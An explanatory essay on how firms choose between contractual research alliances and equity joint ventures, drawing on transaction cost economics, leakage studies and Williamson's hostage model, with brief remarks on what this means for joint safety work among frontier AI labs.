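# Equity joint ventures or contracts: how firms guard against an opportunistic alliance partner, and what suits a shared AI safety effort

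## The two ways to organise an alliance, and why a contract may not be enough

Competing firms sometimes do research together. When they cooperate over a long period but stay independent, economists call the arrangement an alliance. There are two main ways to organise one. The partners can rely on a signed agreement alone, which is called a contractual alliance, or they can set up a separate company that they own and govern together, which is called an equity joint venture.

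Suppose two rival makers of telecommunications equipment want to develop an optical switch. One knows lasers, the other designs the chips that drive them, and neither wants to pay for the whole project alone. The laser engineers will have to tell the chip engineers a lot about their lasers, or the switch won't work. Once it works, the two firms will go back to competing. Oxley and Sampson (2004), who study research alliances, say that partners have to share enough knowledge for the project to advance without letting valuable technology leak. Each firm may also quietly keep its best people off the project. A contract can forbid that, but the other firm has to notice the breach and prove it to a judge.

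### From licence to merger

The simplest option for the two firms is a licence, under which the chip firm pays to use the laser firm's patent and technology moves in one direction only. In a two-way agreement, each firm gives the other something, for instance by cross-licensing patents, but still does its own research. A pooling contract goes further, with the partners combining their capabilities for joint research and usually sharing the results, without creating a new legal entity. One firm might also buy a minority equity stake in the other, which doesn't give it control but does give it an interest in how well its partner does. An equity joint venture goes further still. The last step is a merger, which is no longer an alliance because only one firm remains.

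McWilliams and Gray (1995) describe a similar scale, from pure market exchange, such as an ordinary purchase, to full internalisation, where the work is done inside one firm. Partners gain control but lose flexibility as they move towards internalisation. Economists call the arrangements in between hybrid governance.

Alliances don't always fit neatly on this scale, because a joint venture can include a licence. Read-Rite, an American maker of disk-drive parts, set up a joint venture with Sumitomo Metal Industries in July 1991 to make magnetic recording heads in Japan, and its *Amended and Restated License Agreement* (1996) records that it granted the venture a licence as part of the same deal. Scholars also disagree about whether hybrids are distinct at all. According to *Transaction Cost Theory* (2020), a review by Hennart, Silverman, Ilya Cuypers and Gokhan Ertug, Oliver Williamson treated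 the hybrid as a form of governance in its own right, while Hennart sees only two mechanisms, prices and authority, which alliances mix in different proportions. The dispute matters little to the two equipment makers, who have to choose a mixture either way.

### Where the contract runs out

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms make some things for themselves when they could buy them from others. One reason is that dealing with others is expensive. Someone has to negotiate terms, write them down, check whether the other side keeps to them and go to court if it doesn't. Williamson built a theory of business organisation on these expenses, which are called transaction costs.

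In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) concedes that the concept of transaction costs got a bad name because people could find one to explain any arrangement after the fact. His answer was to count only the costs that differ between forms of organisation. If our two firms would pay their patent lawyers the same under a contract as under a joint venture, those fees can't explain which they choose.

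Williamson's theory rests on two assumptions about people. The first is bounded rationality, an idea he takes from Herbert Simon. People are "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so", meaning that they try to plan but can't think of everything. The second is opportunism, which Williamson calls "self-interest seeking with guile". It includes deceit, shirking, and keeping to the letter of an agreement while breaking its spirit. The theory needs both assumptions. As Hennart and Silverman explain, people with unlimited foresight could write a contract that covered every possible event, leaving a dishonest partner no gap to exploit. Perfectly honest people could leave gaps in the contract and agree to work things out later.

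Opportunism is the contested assumption, but the theory requires only that a few people are dishonest and that nobody can reliably identify them in advance. Williamson himself thought that most people do what they say most of the time. Some management scholars argue that the assumption itself does harm, because managers who learn to expect cheating will treat partners accordingly or cheat first.

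Alain Verbeke and Nathan Greidanus, whose work Hennart and Silverman discuss, raise a more interesting objection. They argue that most broken commitments involve no deceit. The firm promised in good faith, but then its priorities changed or it found that it had promised too much to too many people. They call this bounded reliability, and it seems a fair description of how many corporate projects fail. It also affects the remedy, because the threat of a penalty may deter a partner from cheating but does much less when the partner no longer has enough engineers to do the work.

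Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov (2012), in *The Two Facets of Collaboration*, describe three ways a partner can fail to cooperate. It can contribute less than agreed, take more than agreed of its partner's resources or the results, or use a strong bargaining position to extract better terms. They cite studies that found alliance failure rates well above 50 percent, but they attribute many of these failures to a gradual loss of interest. They also stress that even honest partners have to coordinate their work.

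The last of those failures, in which one side exploits its bargaining position, is called the hold-up problem. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, illustrates it with a standard example, a power plant built next to a coal mine. A long-term contract fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal, but nobody thought to specify its ash content. Ten years later, high-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The mine's owner may be within their rights to deliver it, and can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal because the plant would pay even more to bring coal from elsewhere. The plant's owner may well foresee this, and would then build the plant at an equal distance from several mines and pay for the extra transport.

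Hart's contract is incomplete, like every real contract of any complexity, and he asks who gets to decide about the things it leaves out. He calls the right to make these decisions residual control, and he identifies it with ownership. If the plant's owner buys the mine, the owner can order low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refuses. But the mine's manager then has less reason to look for improvements. She used to run her own business, and now she needs permission to try out an improvement and expects the new owner to take part of the gain.

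Buying the mine helps only because the plant can then replace the manager. If she is indispensable, she can hold up the plant as an employee just as well as she did as an owner, as Hart points out. Research projects have many people who are hard to replace, so shared ownership of a laboratory and its equipment gives the partners little protection unless they also find a way to keep the researchers.

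Hold-up is not necessarily the main worry of alliance partners, either. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2008), in *Strategic alliances*, drew on detailed discussions with practitioners, who stressed the spillover of benefits and harms between partners more than hold-up. Oxley (2009), in *Appropriability hazards and governance in strategic alliances*, the reprint of a 1997 article, treats hold-up over specialised investments as one of several contractual hazards. Leakage and free-riding are also contractual hazards, and they are probably a greater danger to the laser firm than hold-up.

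### The pooling contract and the joint venture compared

The agreements themselves are the best place to see what a joint venture gives the partners that a contract doesn't. *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances* (Sampson, 2004) quotes clauses from a number of these agreements, most of which the firms had filed with the US securities regulator.

Under a pooling contract, each partner mostly decides for itself how to meet its obligations. When Ramtron and Fujitsu agreed to develop ferroelectric technologies together, each managed the part of the programme at its own site. A joint venture usually has a board or committee on which the owners must agree. SICPA Industries and Flex Products appointed equal numbers of members to their committee, and neither firm had to perform any task that the committee had not unanimously authorised.

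Sampson reads this clause as forcing consensus on strategy, and it does. It also gives each partner a veto to bargain with. Hart's plant owner uses a veto to take a share of the mine manager's gains, and a member of a unanimous committee is in much the same position. The clause stops SICPA from pushing Flex into unwelcome work, but it also lets Flex stall work that SICPA badly needs.

Pooling contracts have joint bodies too. Ramtron and another partner, ULVAC, set up a technology committee of the project leaders and one further member from each firm, which met when necessary. ST Microelectronics and Benchmarq each committed at least five employees to a joint team, with one coordinator on each side handling all communications. These arrangements help the partners talk and settle technical questions, but each firm's people still answer to that firm.

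In a joint venture, managers can work for the venture itself rather than for a parent firm. When Parlex Corporation and the Shanghai Radio Factory formed a venture to make flexible printed circuits, they agreed that it would appoint and pay its own general manager. The general manager ran daily operations, set prices and could sign contracts on the venture's behalf. Sampson considers this day-to-day independence from the parents unique to the equity joint venture. The idea is that a manager paid by the venture will use its resources for the joint goal even when a parent wants something else. Sampson claims only that the management is at least partly independent, however, and the parents still control the board.

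The two forms also differ in who owns what goes into the project and what comes out of it. Partners in a pooling contract keep their own assets and divide the results by agreement. Ramtron and ULVAC, for example, each kept the technology they had brought and took equal shares in any invention that either made during the alliance. A joint venture is a legal person, so it can own assets itself. When eNote.com and Seafont formed one to launch a television e-mail service in Australia and New Zealand, each put in $250,000, which the venture could spend only on approved items in its business plan, so neither parent could quietly divert the money to other uses.

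The clause most relevant to Hart's indispensable manager comes from the Read-Rite venture. Sumitomo was to supply most of the staff for daily operations, and these people were to become employees of the venture as soon as practicable. After that, Sumitomo could not recall any of them without the consent of both the venture's president and the employee. This gives a firm strong protection against a partner that sends good engineers at the start and takes them back a month later. However, no clause can make an engineer work hard or forget what she has learned.

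The two forms also differ in how well they handle surprises. Williamson distinguishes two kinds of adaptation. In the first, which he associates with Friedrich Hayek, each party responds separately to changed conditions, as traders do when a price moves. In the second, which he takes from Chester Barnard, people deliberately adjust together under some kind of administration. Sampson considers the pooling contract better for the first and the joint venture better for the second. If the laser in our optical switch overheats and a better mounting will fix it, the laser firm can make the change itself, and a board meeting would only delay it. If the fix is a different laser that needs a different chip, someone has to tell the chip firm to throw away six months of work. Under a pooling contract nobody has that authority, so the partners must renegotiate.

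Because the owners of a joint venture can leave more for the board to decide later, they put less in writing, and a court has less evidence of what they intended. They therefore tend to set up their own procedures for settling disputes, and have good reason to use them.

These clauses are all illustrations, and there are loose joint ventures and unusually strict contracts. Sampson grants that each type varies a good deal, and claims only that the differences between the two types are larger than the differences within each.

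### What the joint venture costs

This control has drawbacks. A joint venture costs far more to negotiate and set up than a pooling contract, and more to administer afterwards. Its decisions are slower, because the board that gives each parent a say has to meet and agree. Its choices can also become political, and projects may survive because they have an influential supporter, even if the partners together would have preferred others. Sampson adds that bureaucratic controls on employees can weaken their incentive to pursue unusual ideas, which is a problem in an organisation whose purpose is research.

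Williamson argues that a firm that buys its supplier cannot let it run independently and step in only when coordination is clearly worthwhile, an arrangement he calls selective intervention, because nobody can enforce the promises it depends on. The owner controls the accounts and can shift profits towards itself. Careless use of equipment comes to light late and is hard to prove. An owner who has promised to intervene only for the common good can always claim that this is such an occasion. The same problems arise if the partners in a joint venture work as independently as they would under a contract and the board intervenes only when coordination is clearly worthwhile. Having two owners watch each other may help a little, but either can still claim that an intervention is for the common good.

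Sampson draws this trade-off as a simple diagram. Let *h* be how hard it is to control a partner's opportunism by contract, *L(h)* the loss that a joint venture would prevent, and *B* the extra cost of the joint venture's bureaucracy. *L(h)* rises with *h*, while *B* stays roughly constant, and the two are equal at a threshold *h\**. A pooling contract is the better choice below the threshold, and a joint venture is better above it. The choice hardly matters close to *h\**, but a mistake far from it on either side is expensive. Firms do make such mistakes, in part because senior executives often agree on what each firm will contribute but neglect the structure.

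Sampson openly assumes that *B* is constant, which may make joint ventures look better than they are. A project too uncertain to specify in a contract will probably also bring more contested questions to the board. If bureaucracy becomes more of a burden as the hazards grow, the threshold moves up, and a contract remains the better choice for a wider range of projects than the diagram suggests.

If rival frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, want to do safety work together, they need to decide when the danger from a partner is great enough to justify a jointly owned company, and what else could give the same protection at lower cost. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly already plan a common standards body (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), and joint research could mean revealing much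 more to each other.

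## How knowledge leaks to a partner, and when firms answer with shared ownership

The laser firm risks giving away knowledge before it has signed anything. The chip firm can't judge what it would gain from the alliance without learning something about the lasers. Once it has learned enough to judge, it already has part of what it came for, and less reason to pay. The laser firm can't take back what it has explained, as it could take back a machine after letting a buyer inspect it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in 1962.

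Patents ease the problem, since the owner can disclose an invention and still forbid others to use it. A confidentiality agreement also helps, if the chip firm will sign one before it knows what it must keep secret. But much of what the chip designers need to know isn't in any patent, such as how the laser drifts as it warms up, which mountings cracked, and which promising material failed after a year of work. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people can't easily write down, and the chip designers will learn it only by working alongside the laser engineers.

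### After the engineers meet

Suppose the firms sign and the laser engineers explain all this. The chip designers also work on other products, in a laboratory that the laser firm never visits. When they leave the bad material out of their next design, the omission leaves no visible trace. They may not even remember where they learned to avoid it.

If the laser firm suspects misuse, it has to persuade a court that the contract covered this knowledge, that the chip firm used it, and that the chip firm's engineers didn't work it out themselves. The last point is especially hard to prove, because competent engineers do work such things out. The evidence also arrives late, and the first sign may be a rival product released three years after the conversation that made it possible. A court can award damages, but it will have to guess how many sales the laser firm lost, and it can't make the knowledge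 secret again.

Economists call this danger the appropriation hazard, or leakage. *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances* (Oxley and Sampson, 2004) lists what a firm can learn from a research partner, and thanks Sidney Winter for the list. The firm can pick up hints about the partner's strategy and about which ideas are feasible, benchmarks for its own work, and the names of people worth hiring away. It can also obtain formulas and designs, or absorb the partner's skills and routines. Oxley and Sampson think that the hints, benchmarks and names will get out in almost any research alliance. A contract or a board can therefore protect only part of what a firm exposes.

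How much the firm stands to lose depends on how easily others could copy its knowledge without an alliance. David Teece, who worked out this idea in the 1980s, uses the term appropriability for an innovator's ability to keep the profits from an innovation. Appropriability is strong when the law protects the technology well or when the technology is hard to imitate. An alliance can weaken it. The laser firm's skill in growing crystals may be safe from most competitors, even without a patent, because nobody can learn it from the finished laser. But a partner's engineer who stands next to the furnace for six months can learn it, and the firm can't write a good contract clause about a skill it can't fully describe.

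The visiting engineer has to understand what she sees to learn from it. Management scholars call this ability absorptive capacity, and a firm builds it largely by doing its own research. An engineer from a rival laser maker would learn far more from an afternoon at the furnace than a chip designer who has never made a laser. But the rival could also help most with a crystal that won't grow.

Free-riding comes from the same difficulty in observing a partner's work. Research often fails despite real effort, so the laser firm can't tell from a disappointing result whether the chip firm had bad luck or assigned its second-best people. It could count the people and their hours, but not measure how hard they thought. Leakage and free-riding also make each other worse. If the laser engineers hold something back for fear of losing it, the chip firm sees a partner contributing less than it promised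 and may do the same.

### Specifying, monitoring and enforcing

A contract can fail because the partners couldn't specify what each may and must do, can't monitor whether each complies, or can't enforce the terms against a partner that doesn't. Each problem arises from different features of the project.

A contract is hard to specify when the technology is new. When 3M and IBM agreed to adapt an existing 3M tape cartridge to IBM's products, they could list what 3M was contributing. Hewlett-Packard and IBM set out to develop advanced fibre-optic components together, so they had to write terms for technology that did not yet exist. Gary Pisano, who studied collaborations in biotechnology, argued in 1989 that an existing technology lets partners "delineate property rights at the outset with far less ambiguity".

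Monitoring becomes harder as the partners do more together, because each added activity involves more people and more meetings where knowledge can leak. It also becomes harder with more partners. Five firms have ten relationships to monitor, compared with one for two firms, and a firm whose secret leaks has four partners to suspect. Enforcement depends mostly on things outside the project, such as the courts and patent laws of the countries involved.

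García-Canal, Valdés-Llaneza and Sánchez-Lorda (2008), in *Technological flows and choice of joint ventures in technology alliances*, add the problem of dividing the gains. In 1994 Corning and Saint-Gobain formed Eurokera to make glass-ceramic cooktops, with Corning supplying the product technology and Saint-Gobain the manufacturing process. Neither firm was inventing anything new, so they could specify in a contract what each would contribute. But they couldn't tell from sales how much of a cooktop's success came from Corning's technology and how much from Saint-Gobain's. Owning shares in a joint company lets partners settle in advance how to divide the gains.

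Some research projects don't need a joint venture. In 1993, Applied Microbiology and SmithKline Beecham agreed to develop oral hygiene products from an antimicrobial agent that Applied Microbiology already had. García-Canal and colleagues argue that a contract is enough here, because the starting point is known and the partners can divide the resulting patents. Research that starts from nothing is much harder to control. They therefore expected joint ventures only where transferring technology made the work hard to monitor or the gains hard to divide. They confirmed their hypotheses using data on 2,853 alliances formed between 1992 and 1999, each with at least one European member.

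### Equity in biotechnology and beyond

Pisano's 1989 article was one of the first statistical tests of whether firms turn to shared ownership when contracts look weak. He compared biotechnology collaborations that included equity with those that relied on contracts alone. He reasoned that owners who share profits have less to gain from cheating each other, and that cheating is easier to notice in a jointly owned company because it has to disclose more to its owners.

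Pisano's results fit the theory. García-Canal and colleagues' table of earlier findings shows that partners in his data were more likely to use equity when they did research and development together, when they combined several functions such as research and manufacturing, and when the agreement covered several products or technologies. However, Pisano put minority stakes and joint ventures in the same category, and a minority stake comes with no joint laboratory or staff who answer to both sides. His results therefore support equity in general but can't show that any of the partners needed a separate company.

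These results may not hold in other industries either. A 1988 study of telecommunications equipment by Pisano, Michael Russo and Teece found that joint ventures were less common when the partners did research together. It used simple comparisons that held nothing else constant, so it doesn't refute the later result. The study also suggested that research partners might manage without a joint venture, since they can often divide the work so that each sees little of the other's skills, and use contract terms to protect what they must hand over in writing.

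Oxley's 1997 study covers a wider range of arrangements, which she orders from market to hierarchy: unilateral contracts such as licences, bilateral contracts (including pooling contracts), and equity joint ventures. She hypothesises that firms move towards the hierarchical end when a project is hard to specify in a contract or hard to monitor. Research and design are harder to specify than the production or sale of something that already exists, and monitoring is harder when a project involves a wide range of technologies or many partners.

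She tested this with an ordered logit, a statistical model for outcomes that come in a natural order. The model gives each alliance a score,

*S = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + e*,

where each *x* is a feature of the project, such as the number of partners, each *b* is a weight that the model estimates from the data, and *e* stands for everything the researcher can't observe. If *S* is below a first cut-off, the model predicts a unilateral contract. Between the first and the second cut-off it predicts a bilateral contract, and above the second a joint venture.

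Oxley found strong support for the theory in a large sample of alliances. Alliances tended to take more hierarchical forms when they involved joint research, combined several functions, or included more technologies or more partners. Whether the partners were competitors or had worked together before made no significant difference. The result on competitors fits the theory poorly, because a rival can do the most damage with what it learns.

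An ordered logit gives each feature a single weight, which applies both to the step from a licence to a pooling contract and to the step from a pooling contract to a joint venture. If joint research often moves firms to take the first step but hardly ever the second, the model will still estimate one effect for both. This matters to anyone choosing between a pooling contract and a joint venture, because some of Oxley's evidence for hierarchy may only show that research partners need more than a licence, which few people would dispute.

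In *Alliances and performance*, Oxley (2009) criticises her own article twelve years later and surveys what others had since learned about alliance governance. She and Sampson had already identified a weakness in both her article and Pisano's, which took the content of the alliance as given and examined only which form the partners chose for it, though the partners choose the content too.

### Doing less together

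Instead of forming a company with a partner it worries about, the laser firm can agree to develop the switch jointly and insist that each firm then manufacture and sell its own version. This can delay the product, since products tend to reach the market faster when researchers, manufacturing engineers and marketing staff work together from the start. Oxley and Sampson suspected that firms often accept the delay, and that direct competitors would be the most willing to do so. A rival can use almost anything it learns directly in a competing product, and even a joint venture may not reduce that danger enough.

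The sample includes 208 research alliances that began in 1996 and had at least one electronics or telecommunications equipment company as a partner. In 63 percent of them, the partners did only research and development. In the rest, they also did manufacturing, marketing or both. A fifth of all the alliances were joint ventures.

Partners with headquarters in the same country, whom Oxley and Sampson assume to be closer competitors, were less likely to extend their alliance beyond research into manufacturing or marketing. The estimate implies that an alliance with an otherwise even chance of including either activity has about a 29 percent chance if the partners are from the same country. Partners whose main business was in the same narrow industry were also less likely to go beyond research, by a similar margin, but this estimate loses statistical significance in some versions of the model.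 In the raw data, none of the 37 alliances that combined research with marketing but not manufacturing joined two firms from the same industry, compared with 15 percent of the research-only alliances.

Alliances were more likely to extend beyond research when none of the partners appeared on a magazine's list of the top 100 technology companies. Oxley and Sampson suggest that firms that are behind will risk exposing their know-how for a chance to overtake the leaders.

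Fear of leakage only partly explains an alliance's scope. Partners with more similar patents were more likely to manufacture together, probably because they understood each other well enough to do it. Most pairs in the sample had very little technology in common, so we can't infer much from the data about partners who know nearly all the same things.

Oxley and Sampson then estimated the choice of scope and the choice of form together, allowing each to influence the other. Broad scope and the joint venture form each predicted the other. They conclude that narrowing the work and sharing ownership are substitutes, so a firm that has done one has less need of the other. The link held for manufacturing but not for marketing. When marketing together looked dangerous, competitors avoided it, whatever the legal form.

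There is also a more mundane explanation for the manufacturing result. Joint manufacturing usually needs a plant with an owner, a payroll and a budget, and two honest firms might well set up a company for this. Joint manufacturing would then be associated with joint ventures even if no firm in the sample had worried about leakage.

### Reading motives from choices

These researchers didn't observe the partners' fear directly, but inferred it from the match between a project's features and the form the partners chose. That inference is reasonable if other motives would have produced a different match, but often they would have produced the same one.

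Chi (1997), in *The Structuring of Interfirm Exchanges in Business Know-How*, points out that an equity agreement usually settles both how the partners are paid and who controls what. When hazardous projects involve more equity, it is therefore unclear whether the partners wanted a share of the profits, a seat on the board, or both. The distinction matters to two firms drafting an agreement because they can share profits by contract without forming a company.

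Firms may choose joint ventures because these help partners pass knowledge to each other, rather than for protection. Frankort (2013) reports that firms tend to transfer more knowledge in technology joint ventures than under contracts. That fits both explanations, since a firm that feels protected will also share more.

*Organizational Choice in R&D Alliances* (Sampson, 2004) tests whether firms use joint ventures to pass on knowledge or to protect it. The two motives predict different choices when partners' technologies are very far apart. These partners have great difficulty understanding each other, so they should strongly prefer a joint venture if its purpose is to pass on knowledge. But they also can't absorb enough to steal much, so a contract should be enough if the purpose is protection. In 232 telecommunications equipment alliances, joint ventures became more common as the partners'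 technologies diverged, then less common among partners with little or nothing in common. Sampson takes this as support for the protection motive.

Her result with Oxley suggests another reading of this test. Partners with very different technologies tend to attempt less together, and narrow projects tend to run on contracts. The partners whose technologies differed most may have chosen contracts because they had planned a small project, rather than because they felt safe from leaks.

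Antitrust law could also explain the narrow alliances, without any fear of leakage, because competitors who extend their cooperation beyond research invite attention from the authorities. Oxley and Sampson answer that American law has been lenient towards joint research since 1984 and towards joint production since 1993. But competitors in their sample most clearly avoided joint marketing, which is neither research nor production. Oxley and Sampson also argue that the authorities look harder at joint ventures than at contracts, so fear of antitrust should mainly affect which of the two firms choose, and that in general it doesn't. Yet firms from the same industry did avoid joint ventures. By their basic estimate, an alliance that would otherwise have an even chance of being a joint venture has about an 11 percent chance if the partners share an industry. Leakage theory predicts the opposite,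 as Oxley and Sampson acknowledge, but this is how a firm worried about the authorities would behave.

Firms also take or avoid equity for other reasons. *Managing Alliance Portfolio Interdependencies for Innovation*, a study of American biotechnology firms, finds that a firm is more likely to use a contract when a new alliance brings resources similar to those it can already get. Boehlje and Akridge (2009) examined more than 400 agreements in food manufacturing, chemicals, agricultural wholesaling and biotechnology, and found that acquisitions and majority stakes were more common where technological uncertainty was low. Perhaps those firms waited to see whether a technology worked before buying it. García-Canal and colleagues cite figures by John Hagedoorn showing that the share of joint ventures among new research partnerships fell from 90 percent in 1970 to under 10 percent in 1998. Partners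 probably did not become trustworthy enough to explain so large a fall.

Finally, all these samples consist of alliances that firms actually formed, so a firm too worried about leaks to form one never appears in the data. Oxley and Sampson checked for this by adding randomly matched pairs of firms that had not allied. Being in the same industry helped predict which pairs would ally, but their findings on scope held after this correction. Even so, only about 28 of their 208 alliances were between firms in the same industry, and most included no leading firm. Frontier AI labs are leading firms in the same industry, and several of the largest have their headquarters in the same city. Evidence is scarcest for partners like these, and it suggests they would rather narrow the scope of the work than set up a jointly owned company.

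## Hostages and credible commitments: how a shared stake restrains a partner

Owning half of a joint venture with the laser firm can give the chip firm something to lose if it misuses what it knows, even though its designers will still remember which materials failed. Economists call this stake a hostage, after the family members rulers once exchanged to secure a treaty. A firm that gives a hostage makes a credible commitment, because it would lose something by breaking its word.

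Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguishes commitments from threats, though firms often make both by investing in something they can't easily resell. A firm can threaten a newcomer by building surplus capacity to keep it out, while a buyer can reassure a supplier by building a plant to suit that supplier's product.

### A buyer, a producer and a cancelled order

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, models the argument with a buyer and a producer. The producer can use general-purpose equipment, which also serves other customers, or special equipment that is cheaper to run but useless if this buyer backs out. The buyer orders one unit and decides whether to take it after learning the demand. Producers compete, so they charge just enough to break even on average.

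Let *k* be the part of the special equipment's cost that the producer can't recover, and *v* the running cost, which it pays only if it makes the unit. Suppose *k* is $15, *v* is $20, and the unit's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Once the $15 is spent, the unit is worth making whenever its value exceeds $20.

If the buyer can cancel for free, the producer has to recover its $15 from the orders that aren't cancelled. It must charge $50, which earns it $30 over the $20 production cost half the time. The buyer then cancels whenever the unit is worth less than $50, so the producer never makes a unit worth $40 that would cost $20 to make. And if general-purpose equipment could produce the unit for $45, the buyer would choose that, and nobody would build the special equipment even though it is the better investment.

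Now the buyer posts a hostage worth *h*, which it loses if it cancels. The producer receives *αh*, where *α* is the fraction of the hostage's value that survives the transfer. The break-even price becomes

*p = v + (k − mαh) / (1 − m)*,

where *m* is the chance that the buyer cancels. If *h* equals *k* and *α* is 1, the price falls to $35. The buyer now takes any unit worth more than $20, because refusing it would cost $15, and the producer recovers its investment either way. The buyer's average gain rises from $12.50 to $17, which is what one firm owning both businesses would earn. The buyer therefore has good reason to offer the hostage without being forced.

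### Why the holder should not want the hostage

Williamson advises a king who must send one of two equally loved daughters away as a hostage to send the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. In business, too, a hostage should be worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder, so cash is a poor choice. A producer holding a cash bond can keep to the letter of the contract but be so unhelpful that the buyer cancels. It can also claim to have spent $15 on special equipment when it spent only $5, or use gaps in the contract to haggle. A buyer that foresees this will offer a smaller bond or demand a better price.

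But a hostage nobody else wants doesn't compensate its holder. If *α* is 0 in the example, the producer gets nothing from a cancelled order and has to charge $40. The buyer's average gain falls to about $13, barely better than with no hostage. Williamson therefore recommends the ugly princess for screening, such as when a seller wants to discourage customers with poor credit, but not when the holder needs to recover an investment. Research partners are probably closer to the first case, since the laser firm cares more about preventing a leak than about being compensated for one.

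A firm that gives a hostage of any kind without receiving one can be exploited by the holder. Williamson proposes that both sides invest in assets that lose value if the relationship ends. In Canada, the oil company Imperial supplied Shell in the Maritimes and received petroleum products from it in Montreal. When each firm in such an exchange builds extra capacity to serve the other, each will be left with its own idle plant if the deal collapses. Neither hands its assets to the other, so neither can profit by provoking a breach.

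Two-way trade also makes a buyer more willing to accept deliveries that are worth making. Suppose the price is $2 and the running cost is $1. A buyer will refuse a unit worth $1.90 to it, even though the unit is worth more than its running cost. If the firms trade with each other on the same terms, and refusing a delivery also cancels the buyer's own sale, the buyer would lose a $1 profit to avoid a 10-cent loss, so it will accept the unit. This works only if both firms have made similar investments, since otherwise one will want to cancel when the other doesn't.

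Canadian competition investigators saw these exchanges as a way to restrict competition. They quoted a Gulf document that described investment in refining and distribution as the "ante" for joining the game. Imperial was unhappy with Shell's rapid growth in the Maritimes, and in 1972 it renewed their agreement only with a price penalty on growth above the normal rate. Williamson thinks there is an efficiency argument for both the required investment and the limits on growth, but a better one for the investment. Rivals can use the hostages they hold from each other to enforce an agreement not to compete, as well as to enforce honest dealing.

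### Equity as a bond

Bruce Kogut, then at the Wharton business school, applies the idea to joint ventures in Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*. He compares them to nuclear deterrence because each partner could lose its investment if either breaks the contract.

Suppose the laser firm and the chip firm each put $20 million into a venture, which buys furnaces and test equipment. The venture owns the equipment until the firms dissolve the venture, so neither firm can simply take it. The laser firm also cannot seize the chip firm's half by alleging a breach, as it could with a cash bond, unless the exit terms let it buy that half cheaply.

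The owners also share the profit, so a firm that damages the venture reduces its own dividends. Kogut warns that this deters a partner only if dividends are the main way the partners get paid. If the laser firm also sells lasers to the venture, it gains by charging more, and half of the extra comes out of the chip firm's share of the profit. Royalties cause the same problem. The partners can then disagree about whether the venture is doing well, even when they look at the same accounts.

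Even without such side payments, a share of the profit is a fairly weak reason to work hard. A half-owner that spends an extra $1 million on good engineers gets back half of what they add, so it profits only if they add more than $2 million. With five equal owners, the threshold is $5 million. The partners therefore need a board that can inspect the accounts and check who actually came to work. But the board has authority only over the venture, and any misuse of the laser firm's knowledge would happen in the chip firm's own laboratory.

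### Hennart's argument about payment

Firms also share profits for reasons other than fear of a cheating partner. Hennart (1988), in *A transaction costs theory of equity joint ventures*, distinguishes "scale" ventures from "link" ventures. In a scale venture, the parents want to replace an unreliable market with their own supply, but an efficient plant is too large for one of them to own alone. A link venture combines different assets from different firms when the markets for both assets fail at the same time.

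The optical switch would come from a link venture. If chip design had a clear market price, the laser firm could pay the chip firm a fee, own the switch, and keep the remaining profit, called the residual profit. This would reward the laser firm for know-how that nobody can price. But if nobody can price the chip firm's know-how either, a fixed fee will overpay or underpay whichever firm receives it. The firms can instead share the residual profit, so that each firm's pay depends on what their combined know-how achieves.

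The laser firm could also buy the chip firm outright, but it would then have to manage the chip firm's other products and staff, though it only wanted help with one switch. The chip designers' know-how is also what economists call a public good within the firm, since they can use it in the venture and still use it in the chip firm's own work.

Hennart's argument fits his broader view of organisation. Hennart and Silverman explain that paying people for output tempts them to cut quality where the buyer can't see it, while paying them for following instructions tempts them to shirk. A firm that is paid from the profit left after costs has less to gain from cutting quality, because it bears part of the loss.

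Louis Silvia supports one step of this reasoning in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. He shows that under certainty and with no transaction costs, lump-sum payments work as well as a joint venture, even when the partners' contributions complement each other. Needing both lasers and chips is therefore a reason to form a company only if there is also some difficulty in pricing or contracting.

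Hennart's case is weaker for a venture that sells nothing. A shared safety laboratory that gives its results away would have no residual profit to pay its owners, and they would value it only for how the results help them outside the venture.

### When it pays to keep faith

A partner has reason to keep its word if

*sV + H ≥ g*.

Here *V* is the present value of the profits the venture would still earn if no one cheated, and *s* is the partner's share of them. *H* is the value of anything else the partner would lose by cheating, such as a bond or future business with the other firm, and *g* is the one-time gain from cheating.

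Suppose the switch venture is worth $100 million and the chip firm could make $40 million by using the laser know-how in a product of its own. With half the shares it would lose $50 million, so it keeps faith. With more owners, each has less to lose:

| Equal owners | Value of each share | Other hostage needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 million | none |
| 3 | $33 million | $7 million |
| 5 | $20 million | $20 million |
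| 10 | $10 million | $30 million |

The table simplifies by holding *V* and *g* constant. Five partners may build something more valuable than two could, but it would have to be worth $200 million for their shares alone to restrain them. They also bring more secrets to the venture, so *g* will probably rise. Unequal shares cause the same problem even with two owners, because the condition has to hold for each of them. In an 80–20 venture worth $100 million, the smaller partner has only $20 million to lose.

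The condition also assumes that the partner is certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught is *q*, the expected loss is *q(sV + H)*. With a chance of one half, the chip firm has an expected loss of $25 million against a gain of $40 million, and the venture would have to be worth $160 million to deter it. In Williamson's model, the producer always knows when the buyer has cancelled. The laser firm may never find out that the chip firm used its know-how, so the hostage is weakest against the danger that worries the laser firm most.

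Even if the laser firm finds out, it has to be willing to punish the chip firm, and dissolving the venture would cost the laser firm $50 million too. If the know-how has already leaked and the venture is still profitable, the laser firm may complain but stay in the venture, and a chip firm that expects this has little to fear. The hostage also becomes a weaker deterrent over time, because by the end of a research project the partners know most of each other's secrets and may have few of the venture's profits left to lose.

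### Large partners and small stakes

How well a $50 million stake restrains a company worth a trillion dollars depends on how the stake compares with the gain from cheating, not with the company's value. But that gain also tends to be larger for a large firm. A trick that saves 1 percent of sales is worth $200 million a year to a firm with sales of $20 billion, and almost nothing to a small rival.

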